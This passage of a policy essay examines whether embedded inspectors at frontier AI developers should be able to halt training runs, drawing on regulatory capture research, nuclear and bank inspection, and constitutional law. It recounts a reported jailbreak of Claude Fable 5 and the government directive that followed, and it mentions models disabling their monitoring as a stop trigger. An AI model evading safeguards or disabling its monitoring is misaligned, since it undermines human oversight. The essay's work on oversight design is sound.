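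The recordings capture her own agency putting pressure on her finding. They can't establish why she lost her job, and they come from one side of a dispute about one bank. Examiners of two large banks at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank supervisor, similarly told GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that managers had altered their conclusions without consulting them.

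A superior who disagrees with an inspector may be right. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), the watchdog for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), investigated a complaint that a supervisor had suppressed inspectors' findings at nuclear plants. It did not substantiate the complaint, and found that the supervisor had sometimes changed position to agree with an inspector. It also noted that the NRC gives staff several ways to pursue a disagreement. Examiners at the FDIC appear to have lacked such options.

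### Evidence from examiners' ratings and careers

Segarra's case is only one example, but the Federal Reserve's confidential ratings cover thousands of banks. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, studied 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023. They predicted each rating from the bank's previous ratings, finances and market data, then measured how far the examiner's rating differed from the prediction. The predictions explained 70% to 80% of the variation in ratings.

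Examiners who worked on site departed further from the prediction than those who worked remotely, by about 12% of the average gap. Examiners based more than 50 miles from the bank stayed closer to the prediction, by about 15%. Beyhaghi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that being on site gives examiners information, especially about banks that are not publicly traded. This is encouraging for embedded inspection, but the measure counts departures in both directions, so it doesn't rule out that some nearby examiners were also more lenient.

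Some examiners were persistently tougher than others. A rating one grade tougher than predicted reduced a bank's assets by 5.9%, while unexpected leniency led to more bad loans later. Strictness also varied across the whole system. Compared with the predictions, ratings were most lenient during the financial crisis, strictest in 2014, and more lenient again before the bank failures of 2023. An examiner's friendships can't explain these system-wide changes, which probably reflect the economy, politics and the agency's leaders. Moving individual examiners around would not fix them.

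Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a summary of recent research, adds that supervisors typically identify troubled banks before they fail. Stricter supervision leads to more and faster closures, which lowers the deposit insurer's costs but also tightens credit. In banking, then, supervisors often seem to have more trouble acting on a problem than finding it.

The best evidence on whether the hope of an industry job influences officials comes from a federal rule tied to pay. Officials who earn above a threshold, $172,400 in 2021, are barred from contacting their former agency on its business for a year after they leave. Those who want an industry job therefore have a reason to earn slightly less. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*, examined the records of 22 million federal employees and found unusually many salaries just below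 the threshold at 33 agencies. They estimate that 49% of staff at those agencies respond to the incentive, giving up about $6,400 in pay.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues then tested whether such officials regulate differently. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was exempt from the restriction until 2013. When the exemption ended, SEC attorneys above the threshold lost some of their outside job options and increased their enforcement work. This is fairly strong evidence that hope of an outside job makes officials more lenient, because the same agency's behaviour changed when the rule did.

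The effect may differ for senior regulators. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang studied their careers and suggest that some of them regulate and enforce actively to show future employers how competent they are. An AI inspector could similarly build a reputation by catching a dangerous run. But the developer's competitors might value that reputation more than the developer would, which would create a different conflict of interest.

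### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on the effect of having the company pay the inspector comes from another experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator. The state requires heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year, who measures their emissions on three visits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement at 473 plants. Half the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. A technical agency repeated a random 20% of these auditors' readings without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

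Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Many of these false readings fell just below the limit, where they looked plausible. Plants and auditors said an audit could cost as little as $200 to $300. Even the average price was less than proper measurements would have cost, so some auditors had probably not taken them. The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. It also reduced pollution, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

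Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest people. Under Gujarat's existing rules, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. Neither rule had prevented widespread false reporting while plants could choose their auditors.

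Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central pay and repeated readings together, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the effect. A smoke measurement is also much easier to check than a judgment about a training run. Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to let developers choose and pay their own IVOs. The government could charge every developer a fee, use the money to pay the IVOs, and assign them to developers. The assignment could not be very random with only a handful of qualified evaluators.

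### Bribes, leaks and grudges

An inspector who can halt a run costing $6 million a day could demand money to leave it alone. Inspectors with the power to close a site have taken bribes. In 2015 a federal jury convicted a mine owner and former Kentucky legislator of bribing the state inspector responsible for the owner's mines to ignore violations. New York's building inspectors can stop construction on the spot. Also in 2015, the Manhattan district attorney charged 50 people, including building and housing inspectors, in cases involving bribes for clearing violations and speeding up inspections.

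In the Kentucky case the owner was buying silence, which is the crudest form of capture. An inspector would find it harder to extort a developer by threatening to halt a safe run if the order lapsed after a day and somebody else then examined the evidence. The developer would have little reason to pay more than the $6 million it would lose from a one-day halt. A 45-day order would cost it $270 million, so an agency head who threatened one could extract far more, though probably in political favours rather than cash, and Congress and the press would be watching.

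Leaks are a risk even if the inspector has no power. In 2011 a chemist at the Food and Drug Administration pleaded guilty to trading on unannounced drug decisions, which had earned the chemist more than $3 million. In 2015 Goldman Sachs agreed to pay New York's financial regulator $50 million after an employee who had come from the New York Fed obtained confidential documents from a former colleague there. An inspector with the power to halt training could also cause the news they traded on. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are publicly traded, and a stop at a private developer could move the share prices of its chip suppliers.

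The obvious precaution is to forbid inspectors and their households to own or trade shares in AI companies and their suppliers, but somebody has to check that they comply. The NRC restricts which shares its staff may hold, and in 2025 its Office of the Inspector General reported on employees who had broken the rules. An honest inspector could also leak company secrets by accident. Wills points out that access to those secrets makes a supervisor a target for hackers.

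Stops driven by personal conviction are harder to recognise, because the inspector may be sincere. An inspector who thinks all frontier training is reckless could treat every odd log as an emergency, while one who thinks the dangers are imaginary would never halt anything, and nobody would notice until something went wrong. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism towards a company, and tells managers to check that inspectors avoid "personal interpretations and opinions". This standard works in an industry with detailed technical rules, but an AI inspector would have few rules to apply and would need to rely on personal judgement much more often.

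A zealous inspector could do only limited damage if holds were short, particularly if unconfirmed holds were limited to a total of 48 hours a month. The agency could also give several inspectors the same old logs and compare which runs each would have halted. An inspector who would have halted five times as many runs as the others might be right, but would have to explain why.

An inspector might also halt a run to help a competitor, perhaps one that had offered a job. A one-day hold would be very unlikely to change which company released first, but a 45-day order could well do so. A company that wanted to use the government against a rival would do much better to persuade an agency head. A competitor could also gain from what an inspector knows. METR now has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and if such teams ever had the power to give orders, it would make sense to keep the teams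 at different companies separate.

### The dispute over evaluators' ties

Some of these suspicions became public in September 2026. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics had singled out evaluators, including people at METR, for their close ties to AI companies and to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider advanced AI a catastrophic risk. Some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies.

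The critics pointed out that one of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. They also noted that an Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well placed to judge its models.

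METR's reply about timing is a reasonable defence of this investigation. In any later assessment of OpenAI, the marriage would be a clear conflict of interest, and the usual remedy would be for that investigator not to take part. The statement about funding is less complete than it sounds, because OpenAI gave the investigators free computing credit for reading the transcripts. The credit was hardly income, but auditors in other industries normally supply their own tools.

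SEC reviewers who came from industry tended to favour their former employers, but the favouritism faded over time, according to Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*. An evaluator who has just left Anthropic could therefore start with OpenAI or Google and assess Anthropic a few years later.

The complaint about effective altruism implies that an inspector who fears catastrophe might halt a run too readily, while the complaint about company ties implies that one with friends at the company might not halt a run when they should. One person could have both biases, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. A belief that AI is dangerous doesn't make a finding wrong, and other people can check a finding against the logs. But the inspector's beliefs matter more once the inspector can give orders on disputed evidence. Companies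 and politicians would have trouble accepting those orders if nearly all the inspectors came from one movement.

The alternatives have conflicts of interest too. Curi mentions contractors such as Booz Allen, which evaluate AI systems for paying clients, and a suggestion from Elon Musk that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Using contractors could lead to the problem that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat, and mutual review would put competitors in charge. Excluding anyone with ties to effective altruism would remove many of the few people able to do the work. Recruiting inspectors from several backgrounds, including computer security and other safety-critical industries, would probably do more for trust.

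### Whether a stop power makes capture worse

A company has more reason to win over an inspector who can halt its training than one who can only issue warnings. How much more depends on how often agency leadership acts on the warnings. Suppose a one-day hold costs the company $6 million and a 45-day order from leadership costs $270 million. If leadership acts on one warning in five, each warning already costs the company $54 million on average, and adding a one-day hold raises that by $6 million, or 11%. If leadership acts on one in 100, each warning costs $2.7 million on average, and adding the hold more than triples that to $8.7 million.

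The power therefore makes the inspector a much bigger target mainly where leadership seldom acts on warnings, which is also where the public most needs the power. The power would matter more if officials began routinely confirming holds. If that raised the share of warnings they act on from one in five to two in five, the company's expected cost would roughly double, to $114 million.

Some people argue that the power to halt a run would reduce capture, because an inspector with legal authority no longer needs the company's goodwill. Leicht makes a version of this argument for outside evaluators, saying that capture is a much bigger problem while companies can choose whether to let evaluators in, and that evaluators could be more adversarial if the government required their presence. Leicht accepts that social ties would remain.

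This seems right, but it is an argument for guaranteed access, which an inspector can have without the power to halt work, as the NRC's resident inspectors already do. An AI inspector with a legal right to see the logs could stop worrying about being invited, but would still need engineers to explain things.

A stop power could give an inspector more protection from pressure within the inspector's own agency. Segarra's boss could press her to change a finding before more senior officials had seen it. An inspector who can order a hold can do so before any superior hears of it, and a superior who wants it lifted then has to say so. The inspector loses that protection if the superior can fire them soon afterward.

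GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) recommends reducing what an industry can gain by capturing its supervisors, limiting its chances to offer them inducements, and encouraging a culture of independence. Splitting the power between the inspector and agency leadership somewhat reduces the gain from capture. The inspector could still impose a short hold if the company had won over only the Secretary. If it had won over only the inspector, the Secretary could still issue an order after hearing about the danger from someone else. But in most cases the Secretary would have no other source, so the inspector's silence would still be valuable to the company.

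### Moving inspectors to another company

Rotation gives friendships less time to form and also changes what people report. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a commercial bank that routinely moved its loan officers to different borrowers. Officers tended to hide news that reflected badly on them. When they expected to move, their reports became more accurate and included more bad news, because it hurt their careers more if a successor found the news than if they reported it themselves. An AI inspector who had ignored an alarm would face the same risk if the next inspector read the old records.

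Regulators disagree about how long a posting should last. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, rotate their large-bank case managers every five years, according to Starling Insights. The FDIC has no such rule for its case managers, and Banking Dive reports that GAO urged it again in June 2026 to consider one.

The NRC has instead let its resident inspectors stay longer at a site. They once had to move after five years, but by 1997 their average experience had fallen and more of them were leaving each year (NRC, 1997). The NRC raised the limit to seven years that year. It raised it again to ten in September 2025 because it was still having difficulty filling the posts, according to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025). Commissioner Hanson (2025) had voted for the change because having to move every seven years made it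 hard to find and keep inspectors. NRC staff thought that other safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity.

Those safeguards are fairly modest. A manager should watch each inspector at work at least once a year and must assess the inspector's objectivity in writing. Inspectors must also spend at least a week a year at another site. In 2025 the NRC missed its target for this kind of outside experience, which NRC staff blamed on the government shutdown. The longer limit is too recent for anyone to know whether it has made inspectors more lenient.

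Rotating inspectors means losing some expertise. If it takes six months to learn a developer's systems, an inspector spends a quarter of a two-year posting learning them, compared with a tenth of a five-year posting. At an AI developer, though, much of that knowledge goes out of date as methods change. A limit of about three years seems reasonable, with an overlap between the old and new inspectors. The NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) typically allows about three months for this overlap at nuclear fuel plants, and normally doesn't let an inspector return to the same plant.

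### Pairs, cooling-off periods and records

A second inspector makes bribery harder, but the effect depends on who has to agree to a stop. Suppose each inspector has a 10% chance of being captured, meaning they would never agree to a stop, and a separate 10% chance of being rogue, meaning they would halt a safe run. Assume these chances are all independent. The table gives the probabilities that captured inspectors could block a necessary stop and that rogue inspectors could force an unnecessary one.

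| Who can order a stop | Captured inspectors can block it | Rogue inspectors can force it |
|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 10% | 10% |
| Two inspectors, both must agree | 19% | 1% |
| Two inspectors, either can act | 1% | 19% |
| Three inspectors, two must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Requiring two signatures protects the company from a rogue inspector but makes capture more damaging, because the company can block a halt by winning over just one of the pair. Letting any two of three inspectors order a halt is the only rule that reduces both risks. The real figures would be worse, since inspectors who share an office and friends are likely to start thinking alike. Choosing inspectors from different employers would help, for instance two from the government and one from an outside evaluator.

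Cooling-off periods, which delay a move to industry, look less useful than people often assume. Using a model based on their data, Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated that extending the federal restriction from one year to two would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of recruits by 0.13%. Doubling the chance of catching and reprimanding lenient officials would reduce leniency by 50% and the supply of recruits by 4.1%. For the same reduction in leniency, the longer restriction would reduce the supply of recruits about three times as much.

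The federal restriction also limits only contact with the former agency, so an official can take a job in the industry the day after leaving. The law is stricter for bank examiners, and senior ones must wait a year after leaving before they can work for a bank they examined. A similar rule for AI inspectors would address the most obvious conflict of interest. But extending the ban to the whole industry might deter the people the government needs, because a year away from frontier research is a long time. A study of more than 35,000 bank regulators' careers, described by PBS, suggests that the prospect of a later job in industry may help agencies hire better staff.

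Agencies can also check the work of people who leave. The FDIC has a policy of reviewing the files of senior examiners who take jobs at banks they examined in the previous 18 months. But GAO found that the FDIC had no process for learning where departing staff went, so it could not reliably tell whose files to review. GAO had already urged the Federal Reserve in 2017 to track where supervisory staff came from and where they went, according to RegReport (2017).

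Written reasons make all of this easier to check. CU Times' *OCC Lacks Policies to Avoid Regulatory Capture, GAO Says* (2019) reports GAO's complaint that the OCC did not require examiners to record their internal decisions or their communications with banks, and let them make some recommendations only orally. The OCC replied that much of this paperwork would not make supervision more robust or independent. It has a point, because inspectors who have to write down every conversation will have fewer of them. An inspector at an AI developer could reasonably record only stops, alarms they decided not to act on, and attempts by the company or a superior to change their mind.

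Somebody else would then re-examine a random sample of the ignored alarms, much as the technical agency repeated readings in Gujarat. If each ignored alarm had a 20% chance of being re-examined, the chance of checking at least one of an inspector's wrongly ignored alarms would be 49% if there were three and 89% if there were ten. Since Kalmenovitz and colleagues expect a higher risk of detection to reduce leniency so much, re-examining a sample may well be the best value of all these safeguards.

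### Protecting an inspector who is honestly wrong

An inspector who might be ruined by a false stop will hesitate to order one. Government inspectors already have some protection. Since 1988, the United States has generally taken a federal employee's place as defendant when someone sues over the employee's negligence at work. Private evaluators lack this protection, and a small nonprofit could hardly survive a claim for a $6 million pause. A law that let outside evaluators order pauses would need to protect those who acted in good faith, but it should not protect anyone who took a bribe, invented evidence or traded on the news.

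For a government inspector, losing the job is the more realistic danger. An inspector who acted correctly on small probabilities of serious harm would order mostly false stops, and a superior who wanted a more compliant inspector could cite any of them as grounds for removal. The law could require an independent panel to read the inspector's written reasons before the agency fired or reassigned the inspector over a stop order. It should also protect an inspector who refuses to change a finding, clearly enough that a court would not dismiss the inspector's lawsuit, as one dismissed Segarra's.

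## Who may lawfully hold the power, and who answers for its use

Protecting an inspector from dismissal matters only if the inspector may lawfully order a halt. No American statute clearly gives anyone the power to halt a training run, so no court has ruled on who may hold it. But courts have ruled on mine inspectors, patent judges and federal commissioners, and under those decisions an inspector could hold the power if Congress drafts the law carefully. The closest real case of a stop order involves a cabinet secretary, whose letter led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

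### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. A source close to the company said Anthropic had notified the government several times about the release and nobody had objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

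On Thursday night Amazon called administration officials to say its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, in Fable 5. At least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. in Washington they gave the company 90 minutes to do so. They cited a national security threat but, according to the company source, gave no details. The models were still available when the deadline passed. A binding written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable 5 at about 10 p.m. Leicht's plan to rely on telephone calls would have failed here, because Anthropic acted only on the written order.

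In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

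On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organisations after deciding that suitable safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later the department lifted all the controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

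Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter blocks more of users' harmless coding requests too.

### Whether it was a false stop

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or pull the model, and reluctantly issued the order after Amodei refused (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been overconfident and that none of this would have happened if it had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

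Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, called the jailbreak narrow and said that withdrawing models over such findings would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic later repeated Amazon's work using other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable ones found the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

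Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was far out of proportion. Her support is a little weaker because Anthropic chose to show her the report. The government has published no technical evidence in reply. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, relays a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though it was unclear why they thought so. On the public evidence, the directive looks like a false stop, or at least a stop much broader than the danger, though secret intelligence could change that.

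A technical inspector could probably have given Amazon's prompts to a few weaker models before Friday afternoon. If those models had produced the same answers, officials would have known that withdrawing Fable 5 would keep little from an attacker. They might have gone ahead anyway, since they also distrusted the company's attitude. The case therefore supports requiring a quick technical check before a long-lasting order more than it supports letting an inspector make the final decision.

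Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. When members pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to the government's AI testing centre (S&P Global, 2026). If the centre assessed the jailbreak before the order, nobody outside the government has seen the result.

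### Export law and training runs

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it now needs a licence. The letter cited the department's power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and its power over exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

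Both are strained when applied to a model that people use over the internet. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. A rule about particular countries is also an odd basis for excluding every foreigner.

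Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the argument that Commerce would probably make, which relies on the rule that releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is an export to that person's country. But someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the weights or the code. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay finds this reply weak because, under the department's own rules, potential access to a technology is not a release.

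Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic and calls the legal framework plausible on its face. Some of a model's answers might count as controlled information, such as those that help someone build a cyberweapon. But Rozenshtein notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, a step it would hardly have needed if Commerce already had that power.

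The same tool would work badly for halting a training run. Export law fits a model's weights better than its other parts, so Commerce could bar a developer from letting foreign nationals handle them. The developer would lose many of its researchers, perhaps including those best able to fix the fault, but its American staff could lawfully continue the run.

A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued over the directive on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026). One of its arguments is that Congress must clearly authorise any government decision of such economic and political importance. The Supreme Court used that doctrine in February to strike down the administration's emergency tariffs. A court could easily apply it to an order halting a training run, so Congress should write a statute that explicitly names the power to halt training, whoever holds it.

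### What Congress and the public learned

Because Lutnick had signed the letter, people knew whom to question. Within a week, four House members, two from each party, sent him the twelve questions in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what the evidence was, whether other models could do the same things, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide whether to restore access. Two of the four, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced their own bills on emergency powers the following month.

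The questions did not produce a public statement of reasons. Kessler testified more than two weeks after the controls ended and said no other department had needed to review the letter. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a supporter of AI oversight, called export control the fastest and least accountable tool the administration had.

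So a cabinet officer's signature told the public who was responsible but very little about whether the decision was right.

### When an inspector must be an appointed officer

The Constitution's Appointments Clause sorts federal officials into three groups. The President nominates principal officers, such as cabinet secretaries, and the Senate confirms them. Congress can let the President, a court or the head of a department appoint inferior officers, who work under someone else's supervision. Everyone else is an employee, and the clause doesn't restrict how an agency hires employees.

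An inspector who can halt a training run might be an inferior officer. Under the test in the US Supreme Court's *Lucia v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2018), an officer holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority. The case concerned judges inside the SEC, who took testimony, ruled on evidence and proposed penalties. SEC staff had chosen the judge who heard Raymond Lucia's case. The Court held that the commission itself should have appointed the judge and gave Lucia a new hearing before a different one, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Holds That SEC Administrative Law Judges Are “Officers”* (2018) explains.

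A permanent government inspector clearly has a continuing position. Whether the inspector's authority is significant enough to make them an officer probably depends on the order. A 24-hour hold that a superior can lift at any time looks fairly minor, but an order that could last 45 days, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobedience, looks much more like an officer's work. Mine inspectors have closed mines for decades as ordinary civil servants, which supports the argument that inspectors are employees. But that practice began before *Lucia*, and two of the justices in that case would have counted anyone with a continuing statutory duty as an officer.

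Congress could avoid the question by having the Secretary appoint each inspector personally. With about 30 inspectors for the six largest developers, the Secretary would have to sign about 30 documents. Skipping this step would be risky because a developer facing a stop order would raise the question, and a court that agreed with the developer might cancel the order during an emergency.

Appointment by a Secretary is not enough if no superior in the executive branch can overrule the inspector. *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerned patent judges appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. They could cancel a patent, and no superior could reverse them. The Supreme Court held that only a principal officer could make such a final decision for the executive branch, even though the patent owner could appeal to a court. It fixed the problem by letting the head of the Patent Office review the judges'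 decisions.

Under *Arthrex*, a Senate-confirmed official must be able to lift a stop order. That official does not have to approve the order first, or even review every one. A short hold easily satisfies this rule, as does an order that takes effect immediately and can be appealed to the Secretary. A panel of outside scientists could lawfully have the final say only if the President nominated its members and the Senate confirmed them, as with the commission that reviews mine safety orders.

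### Stopping first and hearing the company later

A developer might also argue that halting its run before a hearing takes its property without due process. The US Supreme Court rejected a very similar argument in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), a case about strip mining. The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 required federal inspectors to order mining to stop immediately if they found an imminent danger to the public or significant environmental harm.

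In two cases published in Environmental Law Reporter, lower courts disagreed about whether a field inspector could close a mine without prior notice or a hearing. A Tennessee court accepted such orders in *Concerned Citizens of Appalachia v. Andrus* (1980), but a Virginia court objected in *Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Ass'n v. Andrus* that an inspector could close a mine for 30 days. The Supreme Court later sided with the inspectors. It held that the government may act before a hearing when it must move quickly to protect public health and safety, provided the owner gets a prompt hearing afterwards.

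Two features of the mining law helped. First, it defined an imminent danger as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm to people outside the mine before anyone could correct it. The mining companies thought this left too much to the inspector's opinion, but the Court found it specific enough and noted that it had upheld vaguer standards before. Second, the law provided quick review. A company that asked for temporary relief had to get an answer within five days, and the order expired after 30 days unless the government held a hearing near the mine.

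Due process gives Congress little reason to prefer a Secretary to an inspector, because both can act before a hearing and both need a defined danger and a fast review. Fast review would matter more for AI than for coal. A developer losing $6 million a day in idle chips would be out $30 million after a five-day wait and $180 million after 30 days, and a court might well expect faster review when losses are that large. The FRONTIER Act's provisional order ordinarily keeps a company out of court until the Secretary issues a final one, so it seems more open to the objection that review is too slow than a 24-hour hold would be.

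*Hodel* is a limited precedent. The companies sued before the government had enforced the law against them, so the Court approved the procedure in general and not any particular order. A developer could still win a challenge to a specific order by showing that the inspector had no real evidence. Danger is also easier to define in a mine than in a training run. A court would probably accept "the model has disabled its monitoring" as specific enough, but it might not accept "the model seems to be becoming deceptive."

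### Private evaluators and borrowed authority

The people now inside Anthropic and OpenAI work for private organisations, and Congress cannot simply give them the government's power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set hours and wages for their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a new law that let coal producers propose prices, which a government commission approved or changed. In 2025 it let the Federal Communications Commission continue using a private company to run its fund for phone and internet subsidies, because the commission made the final decisions.

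Horse racing is a closer parallel. In 2020, Congress created a private authority to write and enforce safety rules for the sport under the Federal Trade Commission's oversight. One federal appeals court found that the authority had too much freedom to investigate and punish people before the commission could step in. Two others upheld the arrangement, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told the appeals courts to reconsider the question. A private evaluator who could immediately halt a frontier run would face the same legal challenge, with far more money at stake.

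The legally safe arrangement is for an evaluator to recommend a stop and a government official to order it. If the official is on call, this might delay the stop by only an hour. A law could also require the developer to pause whenever a listed event happens and let the evaluator report the event, as long as an official can end the pause. A duty to pause whenever a private evaluator objects would be harder to defend, because the evaluator would in effect decide when to pause. The proposal for rival developers to review each other's models would be even harder to defend if they could also stop each other's runs, because that is close to what the Court rejected in *Carter Coal*.

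A developer can avoid the constitutional problem by giving an evaluator the power to halt training by contract. METR could then halt a run at Anthropic because Anthropic had agreed to it, without using any public authority. Current law doesn't seem to prevent this, but the developer could refuse to renew the contract.

If Congress gave the power only to a Secretary, the Secretary could probably delegate it to government inspectors. Courts usually assume that an official may delegate to subordinates unless Congress indicates otherwise. They assume that an official may not delegate to outsiders unless Congress allows it, as the federal appeals court in Washington held in *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004). Under the FRONTIER Act, an inspector could not halt a run independently, but a Secretary might be able to let inspectors issue provisional orders in the Secretary's name. A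 developer would argue that Congress wanted the Secretary's own judgement, because the bill requires the Secretary to consult an under secretary first. Congress could settle this by naming the inspectors in the bill.

This kind of delegation would make stops faster but would not make inspectors more independent, because the Secretary could revoke the power by memo, perhaps as soon as an inspector first tried to use it.

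### Who can dismiss the people who decide

Until recently, Congress could try to keep such decisions away from politics by creating a commission whose members the President could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the President may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission for any reason. The same day, the Court made an exception for Federal Reserve governors because of that institution's distinct history. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that similar protections at dozens of other agencies are now legally vulnerable.

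An AI commission that could halt training runs would be enforcing a law against private companies, which the Supreme Court regards as executive power. The President could therefore almost certainly remove its members at will. The same is probably true of the commission that reviews mine orders, and of any similar body for AI. Fixed terms could discourage a President from dismissing members but would not prevent it.

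The Court did not decide what happens to inferior officers or ordinary civil servants. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier cases let Congress limit a department head's power to remove some inferior officers, and that *Slaughter* may have called those cases into question. *Slaughter* may also affect civil servants' protection against dismissal. The more power a law gives the inspector, the more likely a court is to treat the inspector as an officer, who may be easier to dismiss. An inspector limited to short holds has a better claim to remain an employee with ordinary job protection.

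Congress can still control how an agency acts. It could require written findings before anyone lifts a halt, or require the votes of commissioners from both parties. The voting requirement would work badly in an emergency, since one commissioner could block a halt by staying away. Requiring written findings only for lifting a halt would not delay imposing one, and a President who wanted a favoured company's run to resume would need someone to sign the reasons.

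### Elected control and favoured companies

The argument for political control is strongest when a stop has large effects outside the company. By June both Anthropic and OpenAI had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, so halting either one's main training run could have changed the price of one of the largest share sales in years. The directive also upset allies. As Nolan reports, the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. A President has a mandate to weigh share prices and relations with France, which an examiner reading training logs does not, and voters can punish a President who decides badly.

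But political control also lets an administration punish companies it dislikes and spare its favorites. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June directive when it came out. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) observes that nobody had explained why the government singled out Anthropic, which led some people to suspect a political motive. Sacks denied any connection.

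Outsiders cannot tell from the public evidence whether the government treated Anthropic fairly. An official said that no other model was as capable as Mythos, which would be a good reason to treat Anthropic differently. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. But Anthropic got an order with criminal penalties rather than a request, and no published criteria explain the difference.

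Favouritism towards a company would be even harder to detect than hostility, because an official who ignores a warning doesn't have to sign anything. This is the best political argument for letting an inspector impose a short hold. The inspector could not keep a favoured company's run stopped for long, but somebody senior would have to lift the hold or let it lapse, and a law could make that decision public.

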